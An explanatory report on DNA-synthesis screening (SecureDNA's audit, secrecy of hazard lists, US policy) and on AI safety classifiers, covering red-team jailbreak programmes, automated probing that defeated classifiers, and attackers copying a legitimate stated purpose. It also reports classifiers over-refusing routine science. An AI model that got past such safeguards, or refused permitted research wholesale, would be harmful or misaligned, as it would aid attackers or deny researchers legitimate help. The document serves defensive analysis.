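The false alarms were 30 fragments from relatives of controlled viruses. None of these relatives was in GenBank, the public database the designers had used to identify harmless sequences. At current rates of DNA production, Baum and colleagues expect about four wrongful denials a day worldwide, compared with about 50 requests for DNA that really is controlled. Mistakes would therefore delay few researchers.

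The paper also reports no false alarms from sequences that were in GenBank. This result follows largely from the design, since the system removes any window it finds in a known harmless sequence. The 30 errors on unfamiliar sequences are better evidence of how the system will perform on new research.

The designers observed no misses among the controlled sequences in the sample. However, these were ordinary orders, and there is no sign that anyone had disguised them. The test therefore shows that SecureDNA would rarely hinder honest customers, but it provides much less evidence of how well the system would resist deliberate evasion.

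### The audit

Sherman and colleagues presented their audit at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. They couldn't find an adequate written description of how SecureDNA's computers communicate, so they worked it out from the roughly 64,000 lines of source code in version 1.0.8 and from the traffic on a copy they ran themselves. They then described the exchanges mathematically and analysed them with a program that searches for every essentially different way an exchange can unfold when an attacker controls the network.

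They found that a DNA company could confirm it was talking to a real SecureDNA server, but the server couldn't confirm which company was talking to it. Because SecureDNA counts queries by company, this flaw meant the server couldn't reliably enforce the query cap. The cryptographers' security proofs covered the blinded hashing but not the query limits.

The auditors rated the risk as low. An attacker would first have to get a company to connect to a compromised part of the system, and monitoring would eventually reveal a suspicious rise in queries. They still thought an attacker could probably have learned some entries on the list.

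The auditors told SecureDNA's developers about the problem before publishing, as the team that studied AI-redesigned proteins had done with the makers of screening software. They proposed a fix of about five lines of code, ran the same analysis on it, and found that each side could now confirm the other's identity. Version 1.1.0 includes the fix.

Sherman and colleagues also found gaps between the published design and the working system. For example, SecureDNA still generated its key in one place, which created the single point of failure that dividing the key was supposed to prevent. The developers said a later update would fix this. Customers' orders appeared solidly protected. The audit didn't cover the biology, the underlying cryptography or the private monitoring software.

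### How much the list's secrecy matters

The audit also records a disagreement about what SecureDNA needs to protect. When the auditors presented the flaw, the developers replied that keeping the list secret wasn't very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. They worried more about the relatively few new hazards that aren't widely known. They also said they relied mainly on monitoring to stop anyone from extracting the list. Their software raises an alert when a company's use looks unusual, and staff can then cut off its access.

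Sherman and colleagues consider the list's secrecy an important goal. SecureDNA's documents call for strong protection, and the designers could have built a much simpler system if they had been willing to publish the list. The auditors accept that monitoring helps, but say it is expensive, hard to sustain for years, and vulnerable to human error. Outsiders also can't check how well the monitoring works, because the software is private.

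Both sides' positions are more qualified than they sound. The auditors rated the flaw as low-risk partly because learning the list would be of limited value to an attacker. In their own paper, published the same month as the audit, the developers call it a "critical feature" that nobody needs to know which windows have variants, since knowing this would make evasion possible.

The value of secrecy depends on the kind of entry. Hiding the sequence of a famous virus achieves little, because an attacker can download it elsewhere. Hiding the current variants is useful until the next change. Secrecy matters most for an unpublished hazard, since a leak could draw attention to a danger few people knew about, and changing the key afterwards wouldn't undo that. Monitoring can limit how much an attacker extracts, but only after some queries have gone through. That may be acceptable for variants, but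 it is a weaker defence for an entry that would be dangerous to reveal even once.

SecureDNA partly follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since its designers published the main software and made the key easy to replace. But an unpublished hazard can't be replaced if it leaks, so the system still depends on keeping those hazards secret.

### Hiding which companies screen

However well SecureDNA hides its list, a customer can avoid screening by ordering from a company that doesn't screen. IFP argues that uncertainty about which companies screen can deter attackers, because someone who can't tell must either risk an investigation or give up.

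IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had it, and IFP reports that theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. IFP also opposes public lists of companies that screen, because attackers could use them to see which ones to avoid.

The comparison with car theft is imperfect because someone planning a biological attack might place only a few DNA orders, so a small chance of getting caught on each one would deter them less. A thief who steals 50 cars, each with a 2% chance of containing a transmitter, has about a 64% chance of taking at least one that does. In IFP's own model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly only after 50% to 60% of companies screen. IFP's target is more than 80%.

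IFP also wants 90% of companies to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As a rough illustration, suppose 80% of companies screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who chooses a company at random then has a 72% chance of getting caught. If only 20% of companies screen, the chance is 18%. If the attacker knows which companies don't screen, the chance is zero in both cases.

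Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, is less optimistic about partial coverage. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he argues that one company's failure can undermine everyone else's work. Which view is right depends on how unsure attackers remain about which providers screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers have publicly identifiable screening. That leaves plenty of room for doubt about the rest, but the doubt will deter attackers only if they believe that many of those providers do screen.

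### The law in late 2026

The United States moved partway towards compulsory screening on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a national policy called NSTM-6. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 letters, verify their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

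Approved screening systems will also have to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If that works, it will make probing riskier, because a flagged order could start an investigation even if the customer places the next order with another supplier. But the certification scheme partly conflicts with IFP's advice, because researchers will need some way to find out which suppliers qualify, and an attacker may be able to use the same information. Some uncertainty would remain, since a supplier without a certificate might still screen orders.

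Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, welcomed the policy but criticised its 50-letter minimum and its restriction to federally funded researchers, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. SecureDNA screens orders of 30 letters or more.

Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Congress hadn't passed it or a related House bill, H.R. 10197, by 12 November, when NTI called on lawmakers to combine the two.

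Other governments were also considering mandates in mid-2026. IFP reported that the European Union had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, Britain had made compulsory screening a priority, and New Zealand had introduced legislation. American rules may affect foreign companies sooner. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening abroad. IFP spoke to at least one German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for American research grants.

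## Safety classifiers on AI models

SecureDNA can base its query cap on how fast a company makes DNA, but a chat service has no such natural limit. An honest user may send dozens of prompts in an afternoon and expects a quick answer to each, so an attacker can do the same without standing out.

Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests. Some also add safety classifiers, which are separate tools that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The service can block or escalate anything a classifier flags.

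Attackers can easily use a service of this kind as an oracle, because anyone with an account can try again, the response arrives within seconds, and one blocked prompt rarely has consequences, since honest users trigger blocks too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which people made about 198,000 attempts to defeat classifiers built by the AI developer Anthropic. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, averaging nearly two attempts a minute. At 40 proposals a week, the invented compliance office would need about 95 years to process that many.

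### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built these classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model into answering a question it would normally refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) worry most about the universal kind because a beginner trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions.

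The team started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example prompts and answers for each category, and the team trained the classifiers on them. The developer can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples.

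One classifier checks each prompt, and a second checks the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to test an early version, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions.

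The testers had more help than most attackers would. Anthropic described the system's design to them, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had met the standard, something a beginner couldn't easily judge alone. But the early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless to most customers.

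A later version, trained only on chemical weapons, raised refusals by about 19 in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or 0.38 percentage points. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of an automated set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the paid testers hadn't attacked it.

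Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. They did this because the second classifier read answers without the prompts, and some answers look harmless until the reader knows the question.

This increased the computing required by half, so they added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and escalates only the suspicious ones. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already calculates as it writes. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the combined score led to a refusal in 0.05% of all exchanges, or roughly one in 110 of those escalated.

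| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Testers' attempts | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The cost saving is large and clear, but the security gain from adding the probe is uncertain. If the last system had been as easy to beat as the one before it, testers would have found an average of 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. The questions and payments also changed between tests. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks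 for the two-stage system that lacked the probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that automated probing had defeated classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. It advised defenders to look for suspicious patterns across their traffic instead of judging each interaction alone.

### What a blocked user sees

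A refusal can come from the model itself, a classifier that reads prompts, a classifier that reads answers, or some other check. The biotechnology software company LatchBio tested the services of four large developers and found that they tended to refuse routine scientific requests more often than requests with a hidden hazard. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* explains that the company couldn't tell which layer was responsible because every refusal arrived as the same kind of block.

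Showing the same generic message whichever layer acted has some security value. If there are four possible layers, naming the one that acted would reveal up to two bits of information and tell an attacker which part of the defence to work on. Even with a generic message, a user who sees an answer stop halfway can infer that the prompt got through and the answer didn't. The developer could prevent this by checking each full answer before showing it, but Sharma, Tong and colleagues wanted to let users read answers as the model writes them.

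An honest virologist who gets the same message when her question about an Ebola test is blocked doesn't know whether the cause was the name of the disease, the genetic sequence she attached, or her whole field. She will probably reword the question and try again, perhaps several times, which makes her look like someone probing the classifier.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, suggests a more useful message that states what proof of identity or training the user needs to get an answer. The virologist could learn that her question falls under restricted virology and that a biosafety certificate would give her access. She would learn why her question was blocked but not how to reword it to get past the classifier, since the message doesn't identify the words that caused the block.

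A stated reason helps users only if it gives the right category. In LatchBio's tests of classifiers that give a reason, one labelled an Ebola diagnostic test "Code Interpreter Abuse" and another labelled a genetic method for controlling malaria mosquitoes "Sexual Content". Either label would leave a scientist worse informed than no reason at all. Developers should measure how often the category is correct before showing it to users, and let users appeal to a human when it is wrong.

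### Hosted and open-weight classifiers

Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own servers, so it can record and limit attempts, close accounts, and fix a weakness for everyone at once. Other developers publish a classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its decisions, so anyone can download and run it. As with any screener that people run themselves, the developer then can't limit attempts or make anyone install a fix.

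A prompt that gets past an attacker's private copy of a classifier will probably also get past the same classifier on a chat service with the same settings. Some open-weight classifiers also give a numerical score or show their reasoning. As with BioRefusalAudit, the service can't keep this information from attackers by hiding it on its own website.

Publishing the weights also lets outsiders check whether a classifier works. LatchBio tested six open-weight classifiers on 73 biology tasks: 33 contained a disguised threat and 40 were routine research. It ran each classifier three times on every task and used the majority verdict.

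Llama Guard 4 did best overall. It caught 76% of the threats but refused 22 of the 40 routine tasks, so it was right on about 43 of 73 cases. A classifier that never flagged anything would have been right on 40. Nemotron accepted 88% of the routine tasks but caught only 9% of the threats. Mistral's Shieldstral gives a score and lets the operator choose the threshold, but no threshold helped because Shieldstral generally scored the routine tasks as more dangerous than the threats.

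Five of the six classifiers refused a set of genetic tools for *Salmonella* and a study of a virus that causes meningitis. LatchBio suspects the classifiers were reacting to disease names, which would make them little better than the keyword filter in the bioRxiv study.

LatchBio ran these tests on its own benchmark and published the results on its own blog. Most of the classifiers weren't designed specifically for biology, and some of the tasks included long files of raw genetic data. The results are good evidence that an operator shouldn't install one of these classifiers and assume it will catch biological threats. They are much weaker evidence about hosted systems that combine several layers.

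### When attackers can copy every sign of legitimacy

Even a classifier that understood every prompt perfectly would face requests that both honest people and attackers make. Someone checking their employer's network for security flaws may need the same analysis as someone planning to break into it, so the service might ask why the user wants the analysis. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, gives an example in which three leading models refused a request, then complied with a second request for identical actions because the stated purpose had changed.

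A stated purpose is both declared metadata and copyable evidence, meaning a signal of legitimacy that an attacker can easily reproduce. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (July 2026) examines how much a safeguard can achieve if all its evidence is copyable.

The formal model starts with one request, including whatever the user claims about their identity and purpose. The service chooses from a fixed set of answers, one of which is a refusal. Each answer a has two scores between 0 and 1. b(a) measures how much the answer helps a legitimate user, and m(a) measures how much it helps an attacker who uses it for the harmful purpose it serves best. A refusal scores 0 on both.

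Before answering, the service may ask questions and observe the replies. This evidence is copyable if an attacker can give the same replies as a legitimate user, with the same probabilities. The attacker also knows the service's policy in advance.

Suppose the service wants its answers to be worth at least q to legitimate users on average. It may choose among answers at random. The least help it could give attackers if it treated everyone alike is:

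Γ(q) = the smallest average of m(a), over all mixtures of answers whose average b(a) is at least q

The main theorem is that when the evidence is copyable, the best possible safeguard gives attackers exactly Γ(q) in the worst case. An attacker who copies a legitimate user receives the same mixture of answers. That mixture is worth at least q to legitimate users, so by definition it gives the attacker at least Γ(q). Conversely, a service can limit attackers to Γ(q) by ignoring the replies and giving everyone the best mixture.

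The paper's example is a request to analyse a software flaw, with four possible answers. The values here are invented.

| Answer | Value to a legitimate tester, b | Value to an attacker, m |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on reducing the risk | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Explanation of the flaw's cause | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Complete working attack | 1 | 0.9 |

If the service aims for q = 0.85, the best mixture gives the explanation half the time and the working attack the other half. Legitimate users get (0.7 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.85 and attackers get (0.3 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.6, so Γ(0.85) = 0.6.

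Suppose the service asks users about their work, gives the working attack to anyone whose reply is convincing, and gives everyone else the explanation. If half of the legitimate users reply convincingly, they still average 0.85. The question seems to help against a careless attacker, whose replies are convincing only 10% of the time and who averages 0.36. An attacker who copies legitimate users averages 0.6, and one who has learned to reply convincingly every time gets 0.9, so the service would do better to ignore the replies when facing that last attacker.

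Asking more questions doesn't help the service if an attacker can copy all the replies. Randomizing its decisions doesn't help either, because Γ(q) already allows for the best random mixture. Combining evidence from many sessions may not help, because an attacker who can copy one session may be able to copy a whole history of them. The minimum amounts of help would then add up, so three sessions like the one in the example would give the attacker at least 1.8 in total.

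The theorem holds even when an answer is more useful to one side than to the other. If every answer with any legitimate value also has some harmful use, then Γ(q) is above zero whenever q is above zero. A service then has to give up useful answers, give up the guarantee that attackers get less than Γ(q), or require a credential that attackers can't copy.

### Testing the assumptions

The proof is sound, but how widely the theorem applies depends largely on the definition of copyable. If some part of a user's behaviour is too hard to imitate, it counts as a different kind of evidence and the theorem no longer applies. Applying the theorem therefore requires finding out what attackers can copy in practice.

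An attacker can easily claim the same purpose as an honest user. The paper cites an espionage campaign disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers falsely claimed to work for a legitimate security organisation. It also cites research on twelve recent defences, in which attackers who knew the defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. This research is weaker support for the point, because an attacker can defeat a classifier without resembling an honest user.

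Other evidence is harder to copy. A beginner may struggle to sound like a virologist through ten detailed questions, although another AI model could help. An account with two years of ordinary research on it takes two years to build, unless the attacker buys or steals one. The theorem ignores the difficulty of copying, but it allows for imperfect copies by subtracting δ, the largest difference in probability that any test could find between attackers and legitimate users. If δ is 0.2 in the example, attackers still get at least 0.4.

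The theorem also describes the worst-case attacker. Real services face many careless attackers, such as the one who averaged 0.36, and a classifier that stops them is useful. It can also block requests that almost no legitimate user makes, since refusing those does little harm. The service can also aim for less than 0.85. If it gives everyone only the explanation and never the working attack, legitimate users get 0.7 and attackers get 0.3, half as much as before.

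Irregular's proposal takes roughly this approach. A service would ignore the stated purpose of each request and weigh its technical content, including how much of an attack the answer would carry out and how much it would help a defender. Experts currently rate these factors by hand. The method considers each prompt separately, so it can miss a harmful task split across several prompts.

Nobody can yet calculate Γ(q) for a real service, because the paper doesn't measure the values of actual answers. The paper's model also ends when the service answers. An attacker who receives help may still fail, and if the service knows who they are, the police may find them. The theorem also doesn't cover open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

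### Access tied to verified identity

The paper's own proposal is to add a credential that attackers can't freely obtain and that helps predict what a user will do with the answer. Suppose the service wants attackers to get at most β. Let d measure how well the credential separates the two groups, from 0 if attackers and legitimate users hold it equally often to 1 if they never hold the same one. If attackers can copy everything else, the service needs:

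β + d ≥ Γ(q)

In the example, keeping attackers to 0.1 requires a d of at least 0.5. If there were equal numbers of legitimate users and attackers, someone guessing from the credential alone whether a user was legitimate would then be right at least 75% of the time. A credential that meets this minimum may still not be enough.

In 2025, Wybitul described how a service could use credentials to control access to sensitive knowledge. Experts would sort the knowledge into categories and decide what proof users must provide for each one. In his example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, laboratory protocols for editing genes require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier would identify the category of each answer, and the service would check whether the user had access to that category.

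Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs less than $2 per user. He calculates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of a service's queries. He considers that acceptable, but it is 17 times the share that Anthropic's newest classifiers refused. He had not tested the framework he proposes.

OpenAI applied a version of this idea to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced security work to a group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that approved customers of its Daybreak programme could use Astra for common defensive tasks. The public version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working exploit to prove that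 a flaw exists, according to the Bulgarian report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

OpenAI also left out users on its free tier and cheapest paid plan, as Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported. Paying for a subscription is poor evidence of good intentions, since attackers can pay too. Vetting requires more evidence, but it can also exclude honest people. An independent researcher who looks for software flaws at weekends may have no employer to vouch for her. Wybitul warns that some countries don't issue the certificates a service might require, and suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get them. He also warns that linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

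People can also steal or lend credentials, or misuse their own. Suppose 85% of legitimate testers hold a credential, attackers can use one 5% of the time, and the service gives the complete working attack to anyone who presents a credential and refuses everyone else. Legitimate testers still average 0.85, while the attackers' average falls from 0.6 to 0.045. But on average, one attacker in 20 still gets the whole attack, while the other 19 get nothing. A group that targets ten credential holders, with an independent 5% chance each time, has a 40% chance of obtaining at least one credential.

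No identity check can guarantee that attackers will never obtain a credential, so verification has to work alongside classifiers and monitoring. If a verified hospital security team suddenly starts asking how to attack a power station, the provider should notice and can revoke the credential. Physical security keys, like those SecureDNA uses for exemptions, would make credentials harder to steal but wouldn't stop an authorised user who turns to crime.

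In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to around 50 organisations, while OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber more widely to vetted defenders, according to Dataconomy (2026). Wider access allows defenders to find and repair more flaws, but it also creates more accounts that an attacker might steal.

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI introduced a specialised version of Astra, which it offers through Daybreak. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. This restricts what the model does as well as who may use it, so a stolen account could be less useful to an attacker. But if the person using the account can type in a new scope, the scope is only an unverified claim. To stop an attacker, OpenAI or the customer would have to check that the user has permission to test the systems named.
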